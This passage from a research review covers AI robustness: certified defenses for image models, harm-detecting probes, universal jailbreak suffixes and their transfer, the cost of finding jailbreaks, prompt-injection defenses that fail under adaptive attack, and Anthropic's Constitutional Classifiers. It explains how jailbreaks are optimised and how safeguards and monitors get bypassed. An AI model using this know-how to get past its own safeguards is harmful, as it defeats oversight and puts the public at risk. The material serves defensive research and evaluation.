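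Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, did much better with two public models that nobody had trained for security. One was an ordinary classifier. The other was a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. Carlini and colleagues used it to clean each noisy copy before classification. Their procedure has four steps:

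1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Classify the cleaned picture.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, and take the majority label.

The researchers removed the noise in a single step, because a diffusion model that works in many small steps tends to invent details that make the picture more realistic but can turn it into a picture of something else. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best for any method, and 82.8% of unaltered pictures were labeled correctly. The advantage disappeared for larger changes. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained system. The researchers suspected that when the noise is very heavy, the diffusion model invents content even in a single step.

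The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p exactly, so the defender counts votes to estimate a value that p almost certainly exceeds. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and 100,000 of each small CIFAR-10 picture. The number of copies also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies and an accepted error rate of one in a thousand, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is above about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 1.6 when σ is 0.5. More noise raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognize.

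### What the certificate does not cover

The radius limits the total change to an image, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number, measured on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. A radius of 0.64 allows one number to change by 163 on the 0–255 scale, or 1,000 numbers to change by about 5 each. If all 150,528 numbers in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels change equally, each can change by less than half a brightness step. The X-Transfer experiments allowed changes of up to 12 steps per number. Changing every number by 12 steps in an image of that size gives a total change of about 18, nearly 30 times the radius. The certificate gives no protection against that attack at full strength, or against a rotated picture or a large sticker if the total change exceeds the radius. It also guarantees only that the label will stay the same, not that the label is correct.

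Later work has raised certified accuracy only modestly. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the cleaned pictures that confused it most, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.0 from 42.8% to 46.6%. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) used a second model to choose the amount of noise for each picture. Their system covers a wider range of radii than Carlini and colleagues' method with σ fixed at 0.5, but is worse at small radii. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 and 17.0% at radius 2, compared with 64.4% and 0% for the older method. The new system took about 23 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture on a single graphics processor, compared with 14 seconds for ordinary smoothing.

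Progress has been greater in extending guarantees to new kinds of system. A vision-language model produces sentences, so there are no fixed labels to vote for. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a classifier to judge each answer, for example as harmful or harmless, and apply the guarantee to that judgment. The guarantee holds only if the classifier's error rate has a known limit. They also found that the method can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies of the input with little loss.

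A hateful meme may combine a harmless image with a harmless sentence, so a safety filter has to judge them together, and an attacker can change both. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* that separate certificates for the image and the text do not guarantee the filter's decision on the pair, because an attacker could stay within the limits of both certificates and still change the decision. They derived a joint certificate, which guarantees the decision against up to a set number of changes to the text combined with changes to the image up to a set distance.

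Xia and colleagues came closest to certifying a shared encoder. Their method averages an encoder's features over many noisy copies of a picture and guarantees that the averaged features stay close to the original ones. They added small modules before and after CLIP and two similar encoders to reduce the effect of noise, without changing the encoders' weights. With CLIP, they certified 72.6% of pictures at radius 0.5 on a 50-class version of ImageNet. This is easier than the full 1,000-class test, so the figure is not comparable with Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%.

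The guarantee was much weaker for matching pictures to captions. CLIP normally found the right caption for 56.1% of pictures, but the best certified figure at radius 0.5 was 9.3%. When a picture has to be matched against thousands of captions, several are often nearly as close as the right one, so a slight shift in the features can change which caption is closest. A certified encoder can therefore provide a guarantee for the products built on it, but that guarantee is less useful for products that have to make finer distinctions.

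### Reading a language model's features with a probe

A language model also computes features that a defender can use. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes thousands of numbers in each of its layers. Some combinations of these numbers reflect what the conversation is about, including whether it is heading toward something dangerous. A probe turns them into a probability of harm:

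P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b

Here h is the list of features at the current token, w is a list of weights that the developer obtains by training on labeled conversations, and b is a constant. The product w · h is the weighted sum of the features. A score z of 0 means a probability of 50%, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −3 means about 5%. This is logistic regression on features that a far larger model has already computed.

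A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic therefore average the score z over 16 consecutive tokens during training. Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability above 99.9%, but the average is about −1.4, which gives 20%. When the probe is in use, it keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it needs to store only one number between tokens.

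Another problem is that each training label applies to a whole conversation. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one may later turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate of harm on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most of the training weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without penalty, but it is heavily penalized for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation.

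Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because the language model already computes the features to write its answer. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate safeguard classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

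The researchers trained such a low-compute detector, a probe, on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. With each detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. This was better than the smaller of two separate classifiers and almost as good as the larger, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the attacks were recordings, so the test did not measure how the probe would perform against someone trying to defeat it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

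Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. A second detector helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and the larger classifier than between those of the two classifiers. This is probably because the probe uses the protected model's internal representation of the text, while a separate classifier has to interpret the text on its own. They chose the best mixture on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, although a simple average did nearly as well.

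A probe can also filter conversations so that only some get a check that takes more compute. In the same test, sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier was more robust than running that classifier on every exchange, and it took about a hundredth of the compute. Anthropic now uses a probe as the first stage of the classifier system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When anyone can hold the weights

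Only someone who runs the model can read its features. A company that keeps the model's weights private can attach a probe that reads them, retrain the probe when a new jailbreak appears, and apply the new version to every user at once. A customer who only sends messages can't inspect the probe or switch it off.

People who hold a model's weights can also use its internal features to weaken its refusals, and they can run the model without a probe or safeguard classifier, since neither is part of the weights. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Davies describes much less progress in protecting models when attackers can manipulate the weights directly. Protection for closed models has improved, although the institute's team had broken every model it tested. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, the team took about 10 minutes to break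 the first and more than seven hours to break the second.

The effect of open weights therefore depends on who runs the copy. A hospital that runs an open vision-language model can add defenses against altered images from outsiders. It can add noise and voting, attach a probe, or replace the encoder with a hardened one, and it can test all of these without asking the original developer. Attackers can study the same encoder, but they can't remove the hospital's defenses. However, someone who wants to use the model to do harm may be running their own copy, in which case they can leave out any defense that isn't in the weights.

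Open weights also help defenders who have no connection to the model's developer. Carlini and colleagues could build their defense because others had published a diffusion model and a classifier, and Xia and colleagues could work on three encoders because the weights were public. Huang and colleagues used public encoders to find a weakness that developers can now test for. Researchers working on attacks or defenses can examine an open model's features as closely as they like, and a defense developed on one model may carry over to others.

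Developers can publish a safer version of a released model, but they can't withdraw or update the copies on other people's computers. Software users who are slow to install a patch usually still want it, because the flaw puts their own machines at risk, but someone who keeps a model because of its weak refusals has no reason to replace it. Even users who want to replace a flawed encoder may have to adapt the rest of their product, which depends on the old features. Xia and colleagues designed their modules to keep the features close to the original ones, so that a developer can add the modules without retraining the language model.

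## Jailbreaks that work across many requests and models

Keeping a model's weights private prevents outsiders from removing its safeguards, but anyone with an account can still try to jailbreak it by sending it messages. Someone who wants help with a long and dangerous project needs a jailbreak that keeps working from one request to the next. Researchers call such jailbreaks universal, but they use the word in two different senses.

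A universal text is a fixed string of characters that a user can attach to many requests. With a universal strategy, the user writes a new message for each request but presents them all in the same way. Recent safety testers mostly look for universal strategies, but they disagree about how many requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, a strategy must work on. Cunningham and colleagues require it to work on more than half of a domain's test questions, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, requires more than three quarters. Neither kind of jailbreak has to work on more than one model, and early results made transfer between models look more reliable than it is.

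### One suffix, several companies' chatbots

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find universal texts. Theirs were suffixes, strings that follow the user's request and usually look like nonsense. A refusal differs from a helpful answer in its first few words, so the researchers looked for a suffix s that made models likely to begin by agreeing, and left the rest of the answer open. They tried to make this sum as small as possible:

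sum over models m and requests r of −log p_m(agreement | r + s)

Here p_m(agreement | r + s) is the probability that model m opens with an agreement when given request r followed by suffix s. The term is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. One request that the model still refuses therefore adds as much to the sum as about 40 that it accepts, so the search favors a suffix that works on all of them. Including several models makes the search favor a suffix that doesn't depend on the quirks of any one model.

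The search needs the models' weights, so the researchers ran it on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families. A suffix they found using 25 requests and one Vicuna model also worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model. They then sent 388 test requests to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and counted a success whenever the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna models | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco models | At least one of several suffixes |
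|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column gives results for an attacker who tries every available suffix on each request. The PaLM 2 figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any was harmful.

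Zou and colleagues suggested that the rates were high on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. This made Vicuna partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, so a suffix that worked on Vicuna had a good chance of working on GPT-3.5 too. They also thought that a filter in Claude's chat interface might have lowered the rates on Claude.

### Where the suffixes stopped working

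Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful answers, and averaged the results over three suffixes for each set of source models. The average increase was zero for one model each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the smaller and larger of two Llama 2 chat models. Even suffixes found by searching directly on the larger model raised its share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average.

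The resistant models had all gone through preference optimization, in which developers train a model on judgments about which of its possible answers is better. Models that had learned to refuse only by copying example conversations were much easier to jailbreak. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They object that most runs of the search fail to produce a transferable suffix, which a reader can't tell from the success rate of the best one.

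Later tests also found uneven transfer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found suffixes on a very small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on the larger and newer Qwen3-8B. The attack succeeded on 99% of test requests to the small model and 15% to the larger one. The 15% rate had leveled off by the end of the test, but the searches were far shorter than those of Zou and colleagues, so longer searches might have done better. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) searched for suffixes on two vision-language models at a time, using text only, and tested them on 14 others. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others.

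### Why two models fall for the same text

Gupta and colleagues use a simple mathematical case to show why a text jailbreak can transfer between models. Suppose two models give identical outputs for every input but arrange their internal features differently. Any text that jailbreaks one must also jailbreak the other. But if an attacker changes the first model's features directly, the same change may not work on the second. If each model has H features and the second arrangement is a random rotation of the first, the change has on average only about √(2/(πH)) times as much effect on the second model. With 4,096 features, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the wrong direction.

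Their experiments fit this account. They jailbroke language models by feeding them optimized numbers in place of words, and these attacks mostly failed on other models. The same reasoning may explain why two earlier studies could not transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, since the language model receives a picture as features. Huang and colleagues' altered pictures did transfer, but they changed what the encoder detected, which is easier than overcoming a language model's refusal.

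Real models don't give identical outputs. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied how similar models have to be for a jailbreak to transfer between them, using 20 open models from three families. They combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting inputs. Another model then scored how helpful and harmful the answers were.

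To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and listed each prompt's 100 nearest neighbors, the prompts with the most similar features. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbor pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two models agree on 50 of every 100 neighbors, their similarity is 50/150, or one third. Rotating a model's features doesn't change which prompts are neighbors, so two models can be similar by this measure even if a change that affects one model would have no effect when applied directly to the other's features.

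The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate another model's answers to harmless prompts. The training raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair and improved jailbreak transfer in all three. This supports the explanation that Zou and colleagues gave for GPT-3.5, although imitation may change more about a model than the similarity measure captures. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on refusal training alone and recommend separate classifiers that developers can inspect and update without retraining the model.

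### What a universal strategy costs to find

Testers now report how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak for closed chatbots with several layers of safeguards. Davies's team broke one model in about 10 minutes and another in more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold difference in expert effort. Both tests concerned biological misuse, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, while the other required a new jailbreak, which a novice would probably have needed far longer to develop.

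That comparison covers two systems in one of the best-defended domains, and the Institute found much less progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models. A single model could be much harder to break for biological requests than for others, because developers may build a monitoring system for only one kind of misuse. More capable models were not reliably safer either. Across the models in a public red-teaming contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort their developers put into safeguards.

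*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak for a model. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software to recombine them automatically, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. They estimated that an attacker with the same software would spend $58 to find a jailbreak for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 that worked across all the domains tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the other model that failed. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

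These prices apply to an attacker who uses this software without much skill. Experienced jailbreakers can learn from partial successes, and for some models their expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Experts have also broken models of the kind that did well. Digital Today reports that the Institute's team needed about six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The Institute has also successfully automated the search for jailbreaks against strong safeguards.

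The newest scores come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the chance that one attempt from a set of jailbreak attacks gets past a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. A low score doesn't rule out a universal strategy, and a 1.4% chance per attempt gives about a 76% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. But a developer may notice and ban someone who keeps trying, and a single success is much less useful than a strategy that works on most requests.

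### Answers that get worse under a jailbreak

A model that stops refusing may still give a poor answer. Angell and colleagues noticed that weak automated judges often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful, and so overstate how well jailbreaks work and transfer.

Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss of ability directly by applying two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The jailbreaks disguised both the request and the answer to get past safeguard classifiers. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first jailbreak and about half under the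 second. A likely reason for the drop is that the model had to decode and disguise text while also working on the science.

This loss gives defenders some protection even when a jailbreak succeeds, but it varies too much to rely on. The Institute says that its universal jailbreaks extract prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The ones the Institute found for GPT-5.6 also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public tests of offensive security, according to Penligent. Forcing attackers to use more elaborate disguises may make the answers worse, but attackers can keep looking for a jailbreak that degrades the answers less.

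For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues judge red-teamers' results by their detail. In their tests, a participant tries to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counts only if it covers at least half as many of the important points as an unprotected model's answer. They class a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets such answers to more than five of the questions.

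By this standard, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 messages to Anthropic's older system, which checked questions and answers separately. They found two in 226,000 messages to a newer system, which read each answer together with its question. That is about one per 53,000 messages for the older system and one per 113,000 for the newer one, although the newer system's rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two vulnerabilities. Four jailbreaks got the older system to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Red-teamers found only one that did this with the newer system, after 100 hours.

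Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on a later version, which adds a probe, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. This is strong evidence that ordinary bounty hunters will struggle, but weaker evidence about the best attackers, because experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

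### The same search as a defense

A developer who finds a universal jailbreak before release can block it before anyone uses it. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 that used the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a countermeasure and tests again. Despite these efforts, the Institute kept finding new ones before launch.

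Developers can also train classifiers on successful attacks. Anthropic used attacks collected from its own red-teamers to set the sensitivity of a first-stage classifier, so that it flagged the vast majority of them for closer examination. Other organizations turn attacks into benchmarks. MLCommons, an industry consortium, scores a system on ordinary test prompts, then on the same kinds of request with publicly known jailbreaks, and reports the difference as a "Resilience Gap". Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests and keeps its test items private so that developers can't train their models on them.

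A benchmark of old jailbreaks is useful for checking whether a developer has dealt with known attacks, since some have not. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI evaluation, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. But published defenses have often done much worse in adaptive tests than in tests with known attacks.

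Bounty programs pay outsiders to search for these jailbreaks. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), by a research manager and the head of FAR.AI, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies require participants to sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability reporting programs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

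### Whether publication helps defenders more

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing their code. Publishing an attack clearly helps defenders. The developer of the affected model can add a countermeasure, and other developers can check whether the attack works on their models too, since some jailbreaks transfer. Researchers can also correct one another, as Meade and colleagues did when they used the published method to show its limits. Keeping an attack secret may not hinder attackers much, since FAR.AI found that a person could locate the components of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes with a web search.

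These benefits depend on someone making the fix. Until then, people who could not have found the jailbreak themselves can use the published one, and existing copies of an open model may never get a fix. In the case of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the developer did not respond, and the published jailbreak also worked on the next model. Jailbreaks can also transfer between companies' models, so a researcher who waits for one company's fix before publishing may still expose the users of another company's model.

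Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose delaying publication, as is common for software vulnerabilities. An independent clearinghouse would receive each report, notify every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at once, and let the researcher publish after a limited period. CERT/CC, a coordination center, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, though developers can choose whether to take part. Gleave's organization tests models for developers and so has an interest in how this system develops, but it is easy to verify that the reporting channels are missing.

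Publishing is easiest to justify for measured results and general descriptions of a weakness. FAR.AI published its prices and its categories of attack but held some attacks back, which lets customers and governments compare models without giving anyone the full set of attacks. Publishing working prompts is harder to justify before the affected developers have had time to respond, and for open models no delay may be long enough.

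Researchers and developers also need to agree on which jailbreaks are serious. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no accepted way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modeled on the standard scores for software flaws. As Ferreira (2026) describes it in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the rating depends on how much ability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A suffix that works on many models but produces useless answers would rank below a strategy that works on one model and yields accurate instructions.

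## Defenses meant to stop attacks nobody has seen

A severity rating helps a developer decide which known jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't help stop unreported ones. To stop those, a defense has to respond to something they share with known attacks, such as wording, effect on the model, or the forbidden content they are meant to obtain. If a new attack lacks that property, the defense will probably miss it.

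Prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, raises the same problem. Developers have four main defenses against these attacks: defensive prompting, training against known attacks, filtering, and rapid updates.

### What each kind of defense assumes

Defensive prompting adds text to the model's input to keep it on the user's task. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted text and outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both use little or no information from past attacks. They are designed for injections that distract the model from its task, so they help less when the hidden instruction looks like part of the task. RPO, another prompting method, searches for text to add to the input that blocks a collection of known jailbreaks. It works on new jailbreaks only if they resemble those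 in the collection.

Training against known attacks adjusts the model's weights using many examples of attacks paired with the right responses. Developers assume that the model will then also resist attacks outside the set. This worked fairly well for images when each training step used a new attack computed against the current weights, as in Mądry and colleagues' method. Developers of chatbot defenses more often prepare the attacks in advance, partly because searching for effective text is much slower than altering pixels.

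Filtering adds a detector that checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Most detectors learn from examples of harmless and malicious text, which helps only if future malicious text also looks different from harmless text. MELON instead checks how outside text affects an AI agent's actions. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text it read. MELON can therefore catch injections with unfamiliar wording, unless the attacker can make the agent behave differently in the two runs.

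With rapid updates, the developer accepts that some attacks will succeed, watches for new ones, and uses examples of them to improve the defense. This works only if the developer notices each new attack before it does much harm and the attacker's next attempts are similar enough for the update to cover them.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, retested 12 published defenses in October 2025. They used automated attacks that try an input, then use the defended system's response to choose the next one. They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The developers of most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

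The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro working as an agent in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where some messages and files contain injected instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defense | Kind | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
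| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Second run | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it almost halved the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. The median successful search took only 13 to 46 attempts, depending on the defense.

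Defenses that rely on training did no better. MetaSecAlign is a model trained to resist prompt injections. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, the attack success rate was 100%.

People were even more successful than the automated search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

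Some defenses did make attacks harder. With one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of contest entries that worked from 11.1% to 0.4%. With one version of GPT-5, however, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a capable attacker with ample computing power could break each defense, not how many resources an attack would take.

### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

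Their results for GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, show how misleading a fixed test can be. With no defense, the fixed attack never worked, but the adaptive attack worked 75% of the time. A researcher who tested a useless defense on GPT-5 Mini using only the fixed attack would therefore have recorded a perfect score.

A fixed test measures the average success rate of a set of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. A filter that blocks 999 of 1,000 test attacks has a measured failure rate of 0.1%, yet an attacker who works out why the other one got through may be able to write many more like it. Public test sets are also small, and developers often build their defenses with the same or similar attacks, so a good score may show only that a defense stops attacks like those used to build it.

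*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends two kinds of test. In one, the developer keeps some attacks out of training to see whether the defense generalizes to similar ones. In the other, an attacker adapts to the finished defense, which helps show whether it has closed off routes of attack or only blocked particular attacks.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks can be smaller than Nasr and colleagues found. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed and best adaptive attack on each of several defenses. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the increase was 11.5 percentage points. Ranking defenses by their results against fixed attacks was still misleading.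 PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign were among the best by that measure, but adaptive attacks on this group succeeded up to 50% of the time. The study also found that training on attacks gave brittle protection when the examples covered too few strategies.

Even a good adaptive test can show only that particular attackers with a particular budget failed to break a defense, not that the defense is secure.

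### Updating a defense after one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) observed in *Rapid Response* that people had publicly broken many chatbot defenses within hours of release, so they tested how well a developer could repair a defense after seeing a new attack. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of each, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input filter on the imitations and on harmless messages.

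Training the filter on both the original examples and their imitations reduced the success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds by 99.6%, averaged over three chatbots. For variants that were not in the training data, the reduction was 93.6%. When the researchers trained the filter on only the original examples, 12% of attacks across both groups still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. Simple rules that searched for telltale patterns of text also worked well on the original kinds of jailbreak, but much less well on the variants.

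The researchers had prepared the variants in advance, so nobody tried to defeat the updated filter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can fix a known jailbreak quickly, but weak evidence that the fix will stop an attacker who knows how the developer makes such fixes. The method also requires a way to recognize harmful answers after the model has sent them. Peng and colleagues consider it best suited to cases where each failure does little harm. Someone who needs weeks of help with a weapon may lose access after the first few answers, but an update comes too late if one answer is enough.

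Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company updated Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards after Amazon researchers found a way past them. The US government learned of the technique in June 2026 and imposed export controls on the model, so Anthropic suspended access to it. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only the reported technique, and the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding. Because access was suspended, attackers could not use the technique while Anthropic worked on the fix, an advantage developers will not usually have. The stakes were also low, because several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

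### A classifier trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that learn mainly from a description of forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, for what the protected model may and may not discuss. For example, the rules allowed discussion of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the rules to write many examples of permitted and forbidden questions and answers, and the researchers then produced translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to check users' messages and another to check the model's answers as it wrote them, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

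The approach assumes that forbidden content will remain recognizable however the user asks for it. This is safer than assuming new attacks will look like old ones, because even an unfamiliar jailbreak has to produce the content. Developers can also extend the protection by changing the rules and generating new training data.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all ten test questions. One apparent success depended on a software error that let the system send a little more text after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

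An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds not in its training data. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this type for a week in February 2025. None of the 339 participants defeated it in the first five days, but by the end four had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Blocking unfamiliar attacks in testing therefore did not guarantee protection against people who had time to adapt. Anthropic made the attacks easier by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week and by automatically telling participants whether an answer was detailed enough.

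### Constitutional Classifiers++, step by step

Because the older system checked questions and answers separately, a user could set up a code in the question and get an answer that looked harmless on its own. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its question. This made disguises harder to find but raised the cost of screening by half, because a larger model now had to read every answer. They reduced the cost by adding a cheaper first check. The final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, works in three steps:

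1. A probe screens every exchange.
2. If the probe finds the exchange suspicious, the system sends it to an exchange classifier.
3. The system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier, giving them roughly equal weight, and stops the answer if the result is too high.

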